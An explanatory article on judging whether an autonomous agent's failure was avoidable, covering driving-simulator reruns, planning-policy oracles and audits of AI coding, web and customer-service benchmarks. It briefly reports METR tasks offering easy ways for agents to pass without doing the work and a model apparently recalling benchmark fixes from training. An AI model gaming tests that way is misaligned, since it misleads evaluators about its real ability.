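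Reactive models can also be wrong about what people do. Nuro's simulated cyclists could brake but not steer, so the model seemed to overestimate injuries in conflicts where a slight swerve might have been enough. Simulated drivers who react too well cause the opposite error, because they may prevent a crash whatever the reference does. A tester can check for this by rerunning the original agent among the same simulated drivers. If the agent no longer crashes, the reference's success among those drivers is no evidence that the original failure was avoidable.

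Both kinds of rerun leave out some reactions by other drivers. A car that stops suddenly or swerves into the next lane may be hit by a vehicle that had no part in the original conflict. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* leaves this risk out because estimating it would require predicting how other drivers behave. A reference policy could therefore get credit for avoiding one crash by causing another, which neither FMCSA's preventability standard nor Regulation 157 would allow.

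## How can a program establish that a better policy existed?

When the reference policy fails, a program can rerun the scenario with many other policies to look for one that succeeds. If it finds one, the failure was avoidable, at least in that simulator and from that takeover point. If it finds none, the failure may still have been avoidable, because the program may not have tried the right policy.

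A random search can easily miss a policy that would have worked. Suppose 1% of a planner's possible settings would have prevented a crash, and the program tries 100 settings at random. The chance that it misses all the good ones is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If 5% of the settings would have worked, the chance falls to 0.6%. A hundred failed attempts are therefore good evidence that such settings are rare, but weak evidence that there are none.

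To prove that a failure was unavoidable, a program has to rule out every permitted policy. Physics alone is enough for only a few failures, such as the one at the blind corner, where the van was 24 metres away when it came into view and the car needed at least 25 to stop.

A successful rerun can be misleading too. The simulated car may brake harder than the real one. A search can also try the same scenario repeatedly, so in the hidden-pit example it would soon find the safe corridor, even though the agent had no way to identify it.

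### Searching for better settings

The simplest alternatives to try are other versions of the same planner. *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Calò, Arcaini and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of a path planner from an industrial partner. In the paper, a failure is avoidable if the same planner with different settings would have avoided it. Applying this definition requires no expert knowledge of traffic.

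Calò and colleagues compared two kinds of search. The sequential search, based on industrial practice, first looks for a collision and then for a configuration that avoids it. The combined search looks for both at once. It found more avoidable collisions, including some where the sequential search found none. They explain that the first step of the sequential search may pick collisions so severe that no configuration can prevent them.

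In the earlier example of a stationary car hidden behind a van, a higher braking limit would have prevented the crash at 40 metres but not at 33. The 33-metre crash is more violent, so a search for the worst crash selects it, and the search for better settings then finds none that prevent it. A single search for both a crash and settings that prevent it would keep the 40-metre case.

After each crash, Nishiyama and colleagues' program rewinds the simulation two seconds and makes up to 100 attempts, one at a time, with different planner settings. It varies the planner's preferred braking strength and the widest and narrowest angles of the area it monitors. The other cars keep their driving policies and respond to the planner's new actions. Nothing in the simulator is random, so a successful attempt would succeed again if repeated.

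If no settings work, the program replaces the planner with a policy built only to avoid crashes. This policy relies on an estimate that Nishiyama and colleagues call the threat:

threat(s, a) = probability of a crash if the car takes action a in situation s and then follows a baseline policy

The baseline policy picks every action at random. Suppose the car brakes now, acts at random afterwards, and crashes in 30 of 100 simulated runs. If it accelerates first, it crashes in 70. The threat of each action is the fraction of runs that crash, so braking scores 0.3 and accelerating 0.7. A second policy chooses the action with the lower threat, braking, and compares the options again a tenth of a second later. Running that many simulations at every step would be slow, so a neural network is trained in advance to estimate the threat. At each step, the second policy draws 30 random combinations of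 acceleration and steering and takes the one with the lowest estimate.

The two checks gave these results, with 15,000 runs in each row:

| Situation | Other cars' driving | Failures | Avoided with new settings | Avoided only by the low-threat policy | Avoided by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car turns right | similar | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
| Oncoming car turns right | varied | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
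| Car crosses from the side | similar | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Car crosses from the side | varied | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

With only the first check, the researchers would have called 133 of the 235 failures in the last row unavoidable. The second check reduced that to 80, and a third might have reduced it further. A known weakness of the low-threat policy is that its estimates assume random driving after the first move, so they can overstate the danger of an escape that takes several well-judged moves in a row.

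The rewind also limits what either check can find. The simulated car has a top speed of 2 m/s and can brake at up to 1 m/s², so stopping from top speed takes the full two seconds. With an earlier takeover, some of the 80 could count as avoidable failures.

The program searched for new settings separately for each crash, and settings that prevent one crash may cause another. The 102 failures avoided this way therefore don't show that any single configuration is better overall. To find that out, a developer has to rerun all 15,000 scenarios with one new configuration.

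### Checking fixed distance rules

Some testers check the car's behaviour against fixed rules and skip the search. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017, includes a rule for how far a car must stay behind the one in front. The rule assumes that the front car brakes as hard as it can. Meanwhile the rear car keeps accelerating until its response time is over, and then brakes more gently than the front car. The distance must be large enough to prevent a collision even then:

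d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, t is the response time, a is the rear car's acceleration during that time, and b and B are the braking rates of the rear and front cars. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, with t = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the distance is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. A car that follows at 40 metres breaks the rule whether or not it crashes.

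Corso and colleagues used a condition from this framework in 2019. According to Nishiyama and colleagues, Corso's team built on a program that searched for pedestrian movements that would make a planner crash at a crossing. They used the condition to direct the search towards crashes caused by the planner's own faults. In separate tests, they rewarded the program for finding crashes unlike those it had already found.

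A rule like this is quick to check because the check needs only positions and speeds. But a breach doesn't prove that obeying the rule would have prevented the crash. The car following at 40 metres might be hit from the side by a third vehicle, in a crash that would also have happened at 57 metres. A car that keeps its distance can also have a crash that another policy would have avoided.

### Generating crashes that a careful driver could avoid

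A program that can freely move other vehicles can always force a crash, for example by driving one straight at the tested car. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents CARS, a generator designed to produce crashes that a careful driver would have avoided.

CARS picks one nearby vehicle as the adversary. It scores all the surrounding vehicles ten times a second and switches to a new adversary only after that vehicle has scored highest five times in a row. A model steers the adversary. It was first trained on recorded traffic, then trained further with rewards for closing in on the tested car and hitting it. To label a crash, the researchers rerun it with both vehicles on their original paths, but a reference driver controls the tested car's speed.

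On urban traffic data, the Fuzzy Safety Model avoided 88.7% of the crashes, JAMA's careful driver avoided 79.7%, and a braking rule from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety avoided 97.1%. 73.8% of the crashes were avoided by all three references, and 2.2% by none. For the remaining 24%, whether a crash counts as avoidable depends on the choice of reference.

The label "unavoidable" can be unreliable. The Fuzzy Safety Model crashed in 11.3% of the cases, but at least one of the other two references avoided the crash in about four-fifths of those.

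Xiao and colleagues applied the same check to crashes from three other generators. The Fuzzy Safety Model could have avoided 44.8% of the crashes from SafeSim, 21.1% of those from a rule-based method inspired by CAT, and 7.3% of those from STRIVE. Part of the difference comes from impossible driving. The rule-based method's adversary exceeded the limits set for acceleration, jerk or sideways force 73% of the time, compared with 0.04% for CARS.

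The percentages are shares of crashes, not of all runs, so they describe the generators and are of little use for judging the tested car. They also don't result from training on the label itself, since the reward that Xiao and colleagues list has no term for whether the reference driver escapes. The reward favours a steady approach, which probably gives a braking driver more time to react.

The rerun can wrongly label a crash as avoidable or unavoidable. The adversary aimed at the tested car's position and doesn't adjust when the reference driver brakes, so escaping may be easier in the rerun than against the live adversary. The reference drivers also can't steer, so they may fail to avoid a crash that steering would have prevented. When the researchers moved CARS to German roundabouts without retraining it, the Fuzzy Safety Model avoided only 57.5% of the crashes. They attribute this partly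 to vehicles approaching from the side, where braking alone resolves fewer conflicts.

### Separating agent errors from environment errors

A warehouse robot may fail to deliver a package because it planned badly or because a pallet blocks every route. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) calls the first an agent error and the second an environment error. The paper's program, AIProbe, separates the two by giving the agent's task to a second solver.

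The tester first lists everything that can vary, such as the size of a grid and the number of lava tiles on it, with a range for each. AIProbe spreads its samples evenly over those ranges and adds a start and a goal to each sample. A planner then looks for a solution in the simulator. It can take the same actions as the agent but doesn't use the agent's model of the world.

AIProbe's planner estimates how many actions are needed to reach the goal, tries random sequences of that length, and continues from wherever they end. If it lands on a forbidden tile, it goes back a step. If this search fails, a second one tries shorter sequences before longer ones to check whether the task is impossible. AIProbe records an agent error if the planner succeeds and the agent fails, and an environment error if the planner fails.

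In the lava test, the planner found a safe route in about 3,185 of 10,000 configurations. An agent with an accurate model of the grid succeeded in all of these and failed in the other 6,815. Its raw failure rate was 68%, but its avoidable-failure rate was zero. A second agent, whose model left out the lava, failed in 2,138 of the 3,185 solvable configurations, an avoidable-failure rate of 67%.

The environment errors are credible here because the grids measure at most 50 by 50, so a search can cover every square the agent could reach. In another test, three agents must occupy three landmarks without bumping into each other. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so no search can cover them all, and AIProbe stops searching after a time limit. On average, it recorded 48 environment errors and 98 agent errors per set of 10,000 configurations. If all 48 of those configurations were solvable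 and the agents failed in every one, agent errors would rise by about half, to 146.

Among solvable tasks, a search is most likely to give up on the hardest ones, where a weak agent is also most likely to fail. Counting those failures as unavoidable therefore tends to make the agent look better than it is. Randomness causes another problem. Mehta and colleagues also test a walking robot in a physics engine that isn't fully predictable, so a sequence of actions that kept the robot upright once might not do so again.

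### What upper and lower bounds can prove

A program often can't find the best policy, but it may be able to put limits on how good that policy could be. Suppose a delivery robot has enough charge for 12 moves and runs out before it reaches a shelf. Counting the squares between them, ignoring obstacles, gives an optimistic bound, because obstacles can only make the route longer. Any working route that a simple planner finds gives a pessimistic bound, because the best route is at least as short. Three failed deliveries might look like this:

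| Delivery | Moves needed if there were no obstacles | Route found | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 11 moves | avoidable |
| B | 14 | none | unavoidable |
| C | 8 | 15 moves | undecided |

In delivery A, the robot had enough charge for the route the planner found. In delivery B, it would have run out even in an empty warehouse. In delivery C, the shortest route takes between 8 and 15 moves, so 12 moves may or may not have been enough.

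Steinmetz and colleagues examined how far such bounds can go in confirming bugs, which for them include successes that cost more than necessary. Suppose a policy completes a delivery in 12 moves and the optimistic bound is 8. That proves nothing, because obstacles may make 12 the best possible. If the program finds a 9-move route, however, the policy wasted at least three moves. In general, if V is the policy's cost, V\* the best possible cost and H a pessimistic bound below V, then

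V − H ≤ V − V\*

and the policy is worse than the best by at least V − H.

The researchers also considered comparing two situations. If a policy does much worse in the second, while the bounds show that the best possible cost can't have risen as much, the policy must be at fault. But they proved that whenever such a comparison confirms a bug, the pessimistic bound for the second situation is enough to confirm it without an optimistic bound. Confirming a bug this way therefore always requires finding something better than the tested policy. Optimistic bounds are still useful in avoidability scoring for proving that a failure was unavoidable, as in delivery B.

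One way to find a better policy with little computation is to change only the next few moves. The lookahead oracle of Steinmetz and colleagues tries every sequence of up to two actions, then returns control to the tested policy. If the policy now reaches the goal, the original failure was avoidable. They compared this oracle with a perfect one, which was easy to build for domains where the agent can undo every action, because every situation there is solvable and every failure is avoidable. For some other domains, they wrote a special program to decide which situations were solvable.

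| Planning task | Failures that were avoidable | Failures that lookahead proved avoidable |
|---|---|---|
| Transport (deliver packages by vehicle) | 100% | 97.8% |
| Blocksworld (stack blocks in a given order) | 100% | 65.3% |
| VisitAll (visit every square of a grid) | 100% | 19.8% |
| Floortile (paint floor tiles without getting trapped) | 4.6% | 0.7% |

A tester who treated a failed lookahead as proof that a failure was unavoidable would make few mistakes in Transport, but would miss four-fifths of the avoidable failures in VisitAll. In Floortile, most failures were unavoidable. The situations came from random walks that the program biased towards likely failures, so the table doesn't show how often these policies would fail in normal use.

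### Comparing an easy case with a hard one

A program can sometimes prove that a better policy existed without working out what that policy would have done. Suppose a car stops in time for a lorry 30 metres ahead but hits one 40 metres ahead, with everything else the same. Stopping within 30 metres also avoids the lorry at 40 metres, so the second crash was avoidable. Software testers call this a metamorphic test. It checks whether two results are consistent, so nobody needs to know the right result for either.

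According to *Action Policy Testing with Heuristic-Based Bias Functions*, by Schuler, Eisenhut and colleagues, Eniser and colleagues introduced such tests for policies in 2022. Later work adapted them to planning tasks without randomness, where a program can calculate from the task description how much easier one situation is than another.

Schuler and colleagues explain how this carries a bound from one situation to another. Suppose the program has a solution with a cost of 5 for one situation, and a second situation is easier by at least 2. The second situation must then have a solution with a cost of 3 or less. If the tested policy's solution there has a cost of 6, the program has proved a bug. The known solution can come from the tested policy itself or from a limited search.

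The proof holds only if one situation really is easier than the other. A program can safely derive this from an exact model, but people can get it wrong. A tester might wrongly assume that removing a car from a busy road always makes driving easier, when that car may have been holding back a speeding lorry.

The program also has to find situations worth comparing. In *New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing*, Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues steer the search towards situations where the policy seems to take a detour. In a task based on unloading parts from an Airbus Beluga aircraft, this guidance raised the share of test situations with a confirmed bug to 52%, from 36% with unguided random walks. In the floor-painting task, it lowered the share from 11% to 5%. These bugs again include cases where the policy succeeded less efficiently than it could have.

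### Deciding whether any safe policy exists

In a small enough model, a program can prove either that a better policy existed or that none did. Jain and colleagues use models that list every possible outcome of each action without assigning probabilities. They call a situation safe if some policy avoids failure whichever outcomes occur. If the agent fails from a safe situation, the failure was avoidable.

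Jain and colleagues' program also works backwards from a failure to find the "fault", a decision that can take the agent from a safe situation to an unsafe one. If a car accelerates towards a wall, every earlier situation in the run is a bug too, even one at the last corner, 27 steps before, because the policy goes wrong somewhere after it. A fault marks the last moment when any policy in the model could have prevented the failure, whereas 3.5 seconds before impact at the blind corner was the last moment when one particular reference policy could have prevented the crash.

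A run that starts in a safe situation and ends in failure must contain at least one fault. The program found a fault in 86% of the failed runs, and almost always exactly one. In the rest, either the agent started in an unsafe situation or the program didn't finish its search.

The fastest method in these tests, TarjanSafe, follows one action at a time and checks all its possible outcomes. If an action leads back to a situation it is still checking, TarjanSafe provisionally accepts the loop, because an agent that loops forever without failing is safe. TarjanSafe determined whether most situations were safe in a fraction of a second.

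Jain and colleagues also tried limiting how often the alternative policy could depart from the tested one. If the alternative is safe with a single departure, a developer knows that changing one decision would have made the agent safe. But with this limit they missed many bugs and didn't confirm bugs any faster. Even if no policy within the limit is safe, one outside it may be.

*Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) shows that TarjanSafe can become extremely slow because it may check the same situation once for every path that leads there. In one family of models, 62 situations in 30 layers have 2³⁰ paths through them, more than a billion.

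Working backwards from the failures avoids this repetition. The program marks every failure as unsafe, then every situation in which each available action could lead to an unsafe situation, and so on. The running time grows only in proportion to the number of transitions in the model. But in practice the models contained so many possible failures that the program ran out of memory while listing them.

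Schmalz and Jain propose a form of policy iteration. Their algorithm starts with some policy, looks for places where that policy is unsafe, repairs them and checks again. Suppose a robot in a corridor can go to its dock or onto a landing. From the landing, its only move is to cross, which may end at the dock or on a wet step. On the wet step, every move may end in a fall.

1. The first policy sends the robot to the landing. The algorithm marks the wet step as unsafe, and then the landing, because its only action can lead to the wet step.
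2. The corridor offers another action, so the algorithm changes the policy there and sends the robot to the dock.
3. The new policy never reaches an unsafe situation. The corridor is therefore safe, and going onto the landing was the fault.

If the corridor led only to the landing, the algorithm would mark the corridor as unsafe too. That would prove that no policy could guarantee avoiding a fall.

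Each round that ends without an answer marks at least one more situation as unsafe, so a model with n situations needs at most n rounds. If there are m actions across all situations, and each action has up to b outcomes, the work grows at most in proportion to b × m × n. For the model with 62 situations, that product is 2 × 62 × 62, or about 7,700. The algorithm can finish early, after checking only the situations that one safe policy could reach.

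The new algorithm was about as fast as TarjanSafe on the earlier benchmarks, and it decided almost every case within a second. Schmalz and Jain then added a version of the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird has to fly between obstacles. When a safe policy existed, TarjanSafe's running time grew exponentially faster than the new algorithm's as the problems got larger.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because n is enormous in most models. Some of the benchmarks have 80 variables with values up to 70, which allows well over 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. The algorithm is fast on these benchmarks only because it can usually answer after checking a tiny fraction of the combinations.

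Even a correct answer can be a poor label for scoring. A policy that circles forever counts as safe, so a failure may be "avoidable" only by never doing the task. Like Naumov and Tao's definition of blame, the standard also requires a policy that would have been certain to prevent the failure, so a crash counts as unavoidable if other policies could only have made it very unlikely.

### Reporting what remains undecided

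The methods differ greatly in what they need. A simulator can return the result of one action at a time, whereas an exact model must list every possible result in advance.

| Method | What it needs | Effort in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| New planner settings (Nishiyama and colleagues) | Simulator, adjustable planner | Up to 100 reruns per failure |
| Low-threat policy (Nishiyama and colleagues) | Simulator, trained estimate of the threat | One more rerun per failure |
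| Reference drivers (Xiao and colleagues) | Recorded paths, driver models | One rerun per driver |
| Independent planner (Mehta and colleagues) | Simulator that accepts any sequence of actions | Up to 1.5 hours per configuration |
| Lookahead and similar oracles (Steinmetz and colleagues) | Exact model | Up to 10 hours for 200 situations |
| Comparing situations (Schuler and colleagues) | Exact model | Up to 4 hours of preparation, then 2 hours for 100 situations |
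| Deciding safety (Jain and colleagues) | Exact model with all outcomes | Up to 30 minutes per situation |
| Deciding safety (Schmalz and Jain) | Exact model with all outcomes | Up to 15 minutes per situation |

Nobody has an exact model for most real agents, so testers usually can't prove that a failure was unavoidable, and many failed searches won't settle whether a better policy existed. The tester should then use a third label, "undecided", and report a range of scores.

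In the invented test with 200 scenarios, only the agent failed in 12, and both the agent and the reference policy failed in 30. Suppose a search finds a successful policy for 6 of those 30, and a bound proves that no policy could succeed in 10 others. The remaining 14 are undecided. The tester now knows of 18 avoidable failures (12 + 6). Adding the 158 scenarios in which the agent succeeded gives 176 in which success is known to be possible, so the rate of avoidable failure is 18 / 176 = 10.2%. If all 14 undecided failures were avoidable, the rate would be 32 / 190 = 16.8%.

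The true rate is between the lower and upper figures if the reruns and the proof are sound. Counting the 14 undecided failures as unavoidable would give only the lower figure, which a tester could keep low by stopping the search early. Reporting a range removes that advantage, because stopping early leaves more failures undecided, which raises the upper figure.

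## When a software agent fails a task, was the task possible?

A driving simulator records a crash when two cars touch, so a recorded crash is almost certainly real. Failures are harder to identify for agents that use language models to write code, browse websites and operate software. Another program usually grades their work, and its grade can be wrong. A tester therefore has to check that the agent failed before asking whether the failure was avoidable.

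### How a correct solution can fail

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it works. The agent receives a project's code as it was before somebody fixed a bug, and the original description of the bug. After the agent changes the code, a program runs two sets of tests that the agent never sees. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second checks that everything else still works. The agent succeeds only if every test passes.

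The tests came with the original fix, so they sometimes check details specific to that fix. In one problem, pylint, a tool for checking Python code, ignored type information when it drew diagrams. The programmer who fixed this added a function called get_annotation, which the tests import by name, but the bug description doesn't mention it. An agent that fixes the diagrams without a function of that name fails before the tests check any diagrams. In a problem from the mathematics library SymPy, the original fix dealt with three separate bugs and the tests cover all of them, but the agent gets a description of only one.

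The pylint problem resembles the corridor with the hidden pit because the agent can only guess the right name. Unlike the fall into the pit, this failure did no harm, because the diagrams now work. Calling it unavoidable would still mark a correct solution as a failure. The tester should count the solution as a success, or repair the test and grade it again.

Auditors need a rule for telling such cases from real mistakes. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) has them look for gaps between what the instructions tell the agent and what the tests require. If part of a solution is missing, the auditor checks whether the instructions mentioned that part or only the tests required it. The auditor also considers whether most solvers would write something that the tests reject. This is a reference policy described in words, much like FMCSA's driver of normal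 judgement.

### How many coding problems are flawed?

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, choosing those that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. In 49 of these, the tests required particular details of the code, as in the pylint case. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out, as in the SymPy case. The remaining seven had other flaws.

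Of the 138 problems audited, 82 (59.4%) were flawed, but the technology news site The Decoder reported that percentage as applying to the whole benchmark. The 82 known flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full set. That is still well above the research institute Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%, given on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

If no agent could honestly pass any of the 82 flawed problems, the highest honest score would be 418 / 500, or 83.6%. The best score when OpenAI published the audit was 80.9%. Suppose an agent passes 404 problems and fails 96, a raw failure rate of 19.2%. If its failures include all 82 flawed problems, it failed 14 of the other 418, or 3.3%.

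That calculation probably overstates the damage. OpenAI described the flawed problems as extremely difficult or impossible, so a lucky guess could pass some of them. o3 may have passed some, since OpenAI selected problems that o3 didn't solve *consistently*. A later model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

OpenAI took those 31 successes as a sign that the model had seen material about the fixes in training. In one problem, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called edit_only that the description doesn't mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter and the version of Django that introduced it.

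Remembered fixes also distort the corrected score. If 31 of the agent's 404 passes were on flawed problems, it failed 51 flawed problems and 45 of the 418 others. Its failure rate on those others is then 10.8%, more than three times the earlier figure. A tester therefore has to check which problems an agent failed rather than just subtract 82 from the total.

Evidence from real rejected solutions is more reassuring. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, asked maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects to review code that had failed the tests. In March, METR (2026) reported that the tests had rejected a valid solution for only 1 of 27 problems. This is consistent with OpenAI's audit because OpenAI checked whether a problem's tests *could* reject good work, and an agent that misunderstands the bug deserves to fail even if the tests are too narrow. OpenAI also looked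 only at problems that were hard for o3. METR's sample is small, and 1 in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

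Some of the tasks counted as broken must be possible to pass. Otherwise the highest possible score would be 72.6% by the first count and 65.9% by the second, yet the best models had reached 80.3%. A model with that score has passed about 587 tasks, including at least 56 of the 200 broken tasks in the first count or 105 of the 249 in the second. Some broken tasks are easier to pass because their tests check so little that an incomplete fix is accepted. The engineers picked this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark.

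### Errors in mathematics, web and desktop tasks

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. A model can run Python code while it works, and it scores one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, a total of 147 (42%), according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. When the stored answer to a problem is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no point. But the 42% doesn't measure how many points models lost this way, because a model that would also have failed the corrected problem lost none.

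Measuring how often failures are wrongly recorded requires examining the failures themselves. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this for 150 runs on five benchmarks of web and desktop work. Two language models judged every run from its screenshots and recorded actions. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 runs, including all 74 on which the models disagreed.

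| Benchmark | Recorded failures | Agent really failed | Correct result rejected | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop) | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena (websites) | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena (office software) | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench (open web) | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| **Total** | **150** | **122** | **16** | **7** | **5** |

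The 16 rejected results and the seven broken tasks need different corrections. In WebArena, one agent correctly listed the five posts that the task asked for, but the checker marked it wrong. That run should count as a success. In an OSWorld task, the agent had to report the battery level of a virtual machine that contained no battery data. That run is still a failure, but an unavoidable one, an example of what Mehta and colleagues call an environment error. The obstacles in the AssistantBench cases are less permanent. An agent looking for a place to eat met a search-engine error and then a test meant to block bots, but a run on another day might have got through.

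The share of wrong verdicts here is 23 in 150, or 15%, much lower than the 59.4% of problems in OpenAI's audit. OpenAI had picked problems that a strong model struggled with, which raises the share of flawed ones. As an agent improves, a larger share of its failures comes from flaws in the benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has 82 impossible tasks and 418 sound ones. An agent that fails half of the sound tasks has 291 failures, and 28% of them are on impossible tasks. A better agent that fails only 14 sound tasks has 96 failures, and 85% of them are on impossible tasks.

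Checking a benchmark once before release may not be enough. Three experts had reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified, and *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) cites its later troubles as evidence against relying on a single review. Newer benchmarks have faults too. *Veritas* (2026) found that the checkers for 27 of 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam either accepted a wrong result or rejected a correct one. In MCP-Atlas, which a language model grades, 72 of 500 tasks received different verdicts for identical input.

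### A scoring error that hid most of the failures

A faulty scorer can also count failures as successes. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes such a fault in tests that used τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. The agent talks to a simulated customer and changes a shop's database, for example by cancelling an order. The scoring function compares the final database with the one that a stored list of correct actions would produce, and checks that the agent gave the customer certain information.

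To make the comparison, the function records the state of the agent's database, resets the database and carries out the correct actions. It returns the right result but never restores the agent's version. Chen's own testing program scored each run a second time after the session ended. By then the database held the results of the correct actions, whatever the agent had done, so an agent that said goodbye without changing anything could pass the database check.

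Chen replayed the recorded actions of all 4,320 runs on a clean database. The number that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest recorded score of the four agents, 98.0%, but came third after the correction, behind two of the three Qwen models. The error arises only when a separate program scores the run afterwards, so it does not affect results from τ-bench's own runner.

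Of the 1,491 runs that failed, 1,244 (83%) were recorded as successes. Avoidability scoring starts with recorded failures, so a tester would never have looked at those runs. If the same faulty program had also scored a reference policy, that policy would have seemed to succeed almost every time, and nearly all of the 247 recorded failures would have counted as avoidable.

### What can stand in for a reference policy?

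Even with sound scoring, testers need something to compare the agent with. There is no standard model of a competent office worker or programmer equivalent to JAMA's careful driver. Testers can use a stored solution, a person working under a time limit, another model, or another run of the same model. In the pylint problem, testers would probably label an agent that fixed the bug but chose a different function name differently depending on which comparison they used.

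| Stand-in | Probable result | Label for the agent's failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stored solution | Passes, because the tests came with it | avoidable |
| Person who sees only the bug description | Fails, unless they guess the name | unavoidable |
| Another model that remembers the fix | Passes | avoidable |
| Same model, run again | Fails, unless it guesses the name | unavoidable |

The easiest way to check whether a task was possible is to run a stored solution, which most coding benchmarks already include. If it passes in the agent's environment, the task can be done and the tests accept at least one solution. But its author may have had information that the agent lacked, so a pass doesn't show that the agent could have succeeded with what it knew.

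A stored solution can also stop working when conditions change. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 under security restrictions like those companies impose. The agents had limited internet access, could write to only a few folders and had no administrator rights. The benchmark's stored solutions still worked for 50 tasks. For another 32, the researchers wrote new solutions that obeyed the restrictions. The last seven tasks required something the restrictions forbade. A tester who relied on the stored solutions would have called failures on 39 tasks unavoidable, although 32 of those tasks were possible.

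The researchers also found tests that were too narrow. On one task, the original test passed none of 36 attempts under the restrictions, while a broadened version passed 29 of 36.

Maintainers may reject a solution even if it passes every test. METR gave maintainers 47 human-written fixes that their projects had accepted years before, without saying who wrote them. They would have accepted only about 68%. They would also have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for their strictness with human work. If success means a maintainer's approval, the stored solution fails in about a third of the problems, and those problems no longer count toward the avoidable-failure rate.

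### A person working against the clock

A skilled person is the closest match to the competent and careful driver. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) timed people who knew the field but had no background on the particular task. If such a person finishes with the agent's instructions and tools, the task is possible without inside information, and the time they took helps the tester set a fair limit. A person's failure is weaker evidence that the task is impossible, since people get tired and give up. Some tasks, such as reading ten thousand files in an hour, are easier for a machine, and judging the agent by human performance would excuse it for failing them.

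Long tasks make this method expensive. In its January update, METR (2026) had 31 tasks that it expected to take a person eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five and used estimates for the other 26. An estimate can be good enough for ranking tasks by length, but it doesn't show that anybody completed the task. So this evidence is scarcest for the longest tasks, where agents are most likely to fail.

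The same update shows why somebody should try the tasks. METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others. Generally, these tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or easy ways for agents to pass without doing the work.

### Another model, or the same model again

Another model can attempt every task under the same conditions as the agent, at far less cost than a person. Its success shows that the task was possible, unless it remembered the answer, as GPT-5.2 seems to have done with the Django problem. If both fail, that is only weak evidence that the task was impossible, because models may share weaknesses. In tests by Davidovich and colleagues, twelve agents made 36 unrestricted attempts at the task make-doom-for-mips and all failed, although the benchmark has a stored solution.

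The software around the model also affects whether it passes, because that software supplies the model's tools and controls what input it receives. Davidovich and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna in two such programs, again without restrictions. It passed 71.9% of runs in Codex and 34.5% in Grok Build. Many of its failures in Grok Build were therefore avoidable under the other-settings definition, and a developer could prevent them without changing the model. A tester who compares two models in different programs can't tell whether the models or the programs caused the difference in their results.

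The simplest stand-in is the same model on another run. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed results from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which agents use everyday and professional software. It has 108 tasks, and 22 models attempted each one three times. Leaving out incomplete sets gives 2,286 pairs of a model and a task:

| Result of three runs | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Three successes | 286 | 12.5% |
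| Two successes, one failure | 248 | 10.8% |
| One success, two failures | 267 | 11.7% |
| Three failures | 1,485 | 65.0% |

In the 515 mixed pairs, 22.5% of the total, the model succeeded at least once, so it was capable of the task. These pairs contain 248 + 2 × 267 = 782 failures, or 15% of all 5,237. The rest come from pairs with three failures, which don't prove that a task is impossible. A model that succeeds one time in five will fail three times in a row 51% of the time (0.8³). The best model in the data, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, succeeded in only 38.6% of runs, so stronger models would probably show that more of the tasks are possible.

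A successful rerun after a failure shows that the agent is inconsistent, which is useful to know because developers can often reduce inconsistency. It doesn't show that the agent is worse than a competent policy, as the earlier example of an agent that makes mistakes at random illustrates.

Lee attributes the mixed results to randomness in the model's choices alone. But a website outage during one run would also produce mixed results, and so would a grader that gives different verdicts for identical input, as in MCP-Atlas. A tester can rule out the grader by scoring the same finished run several times.

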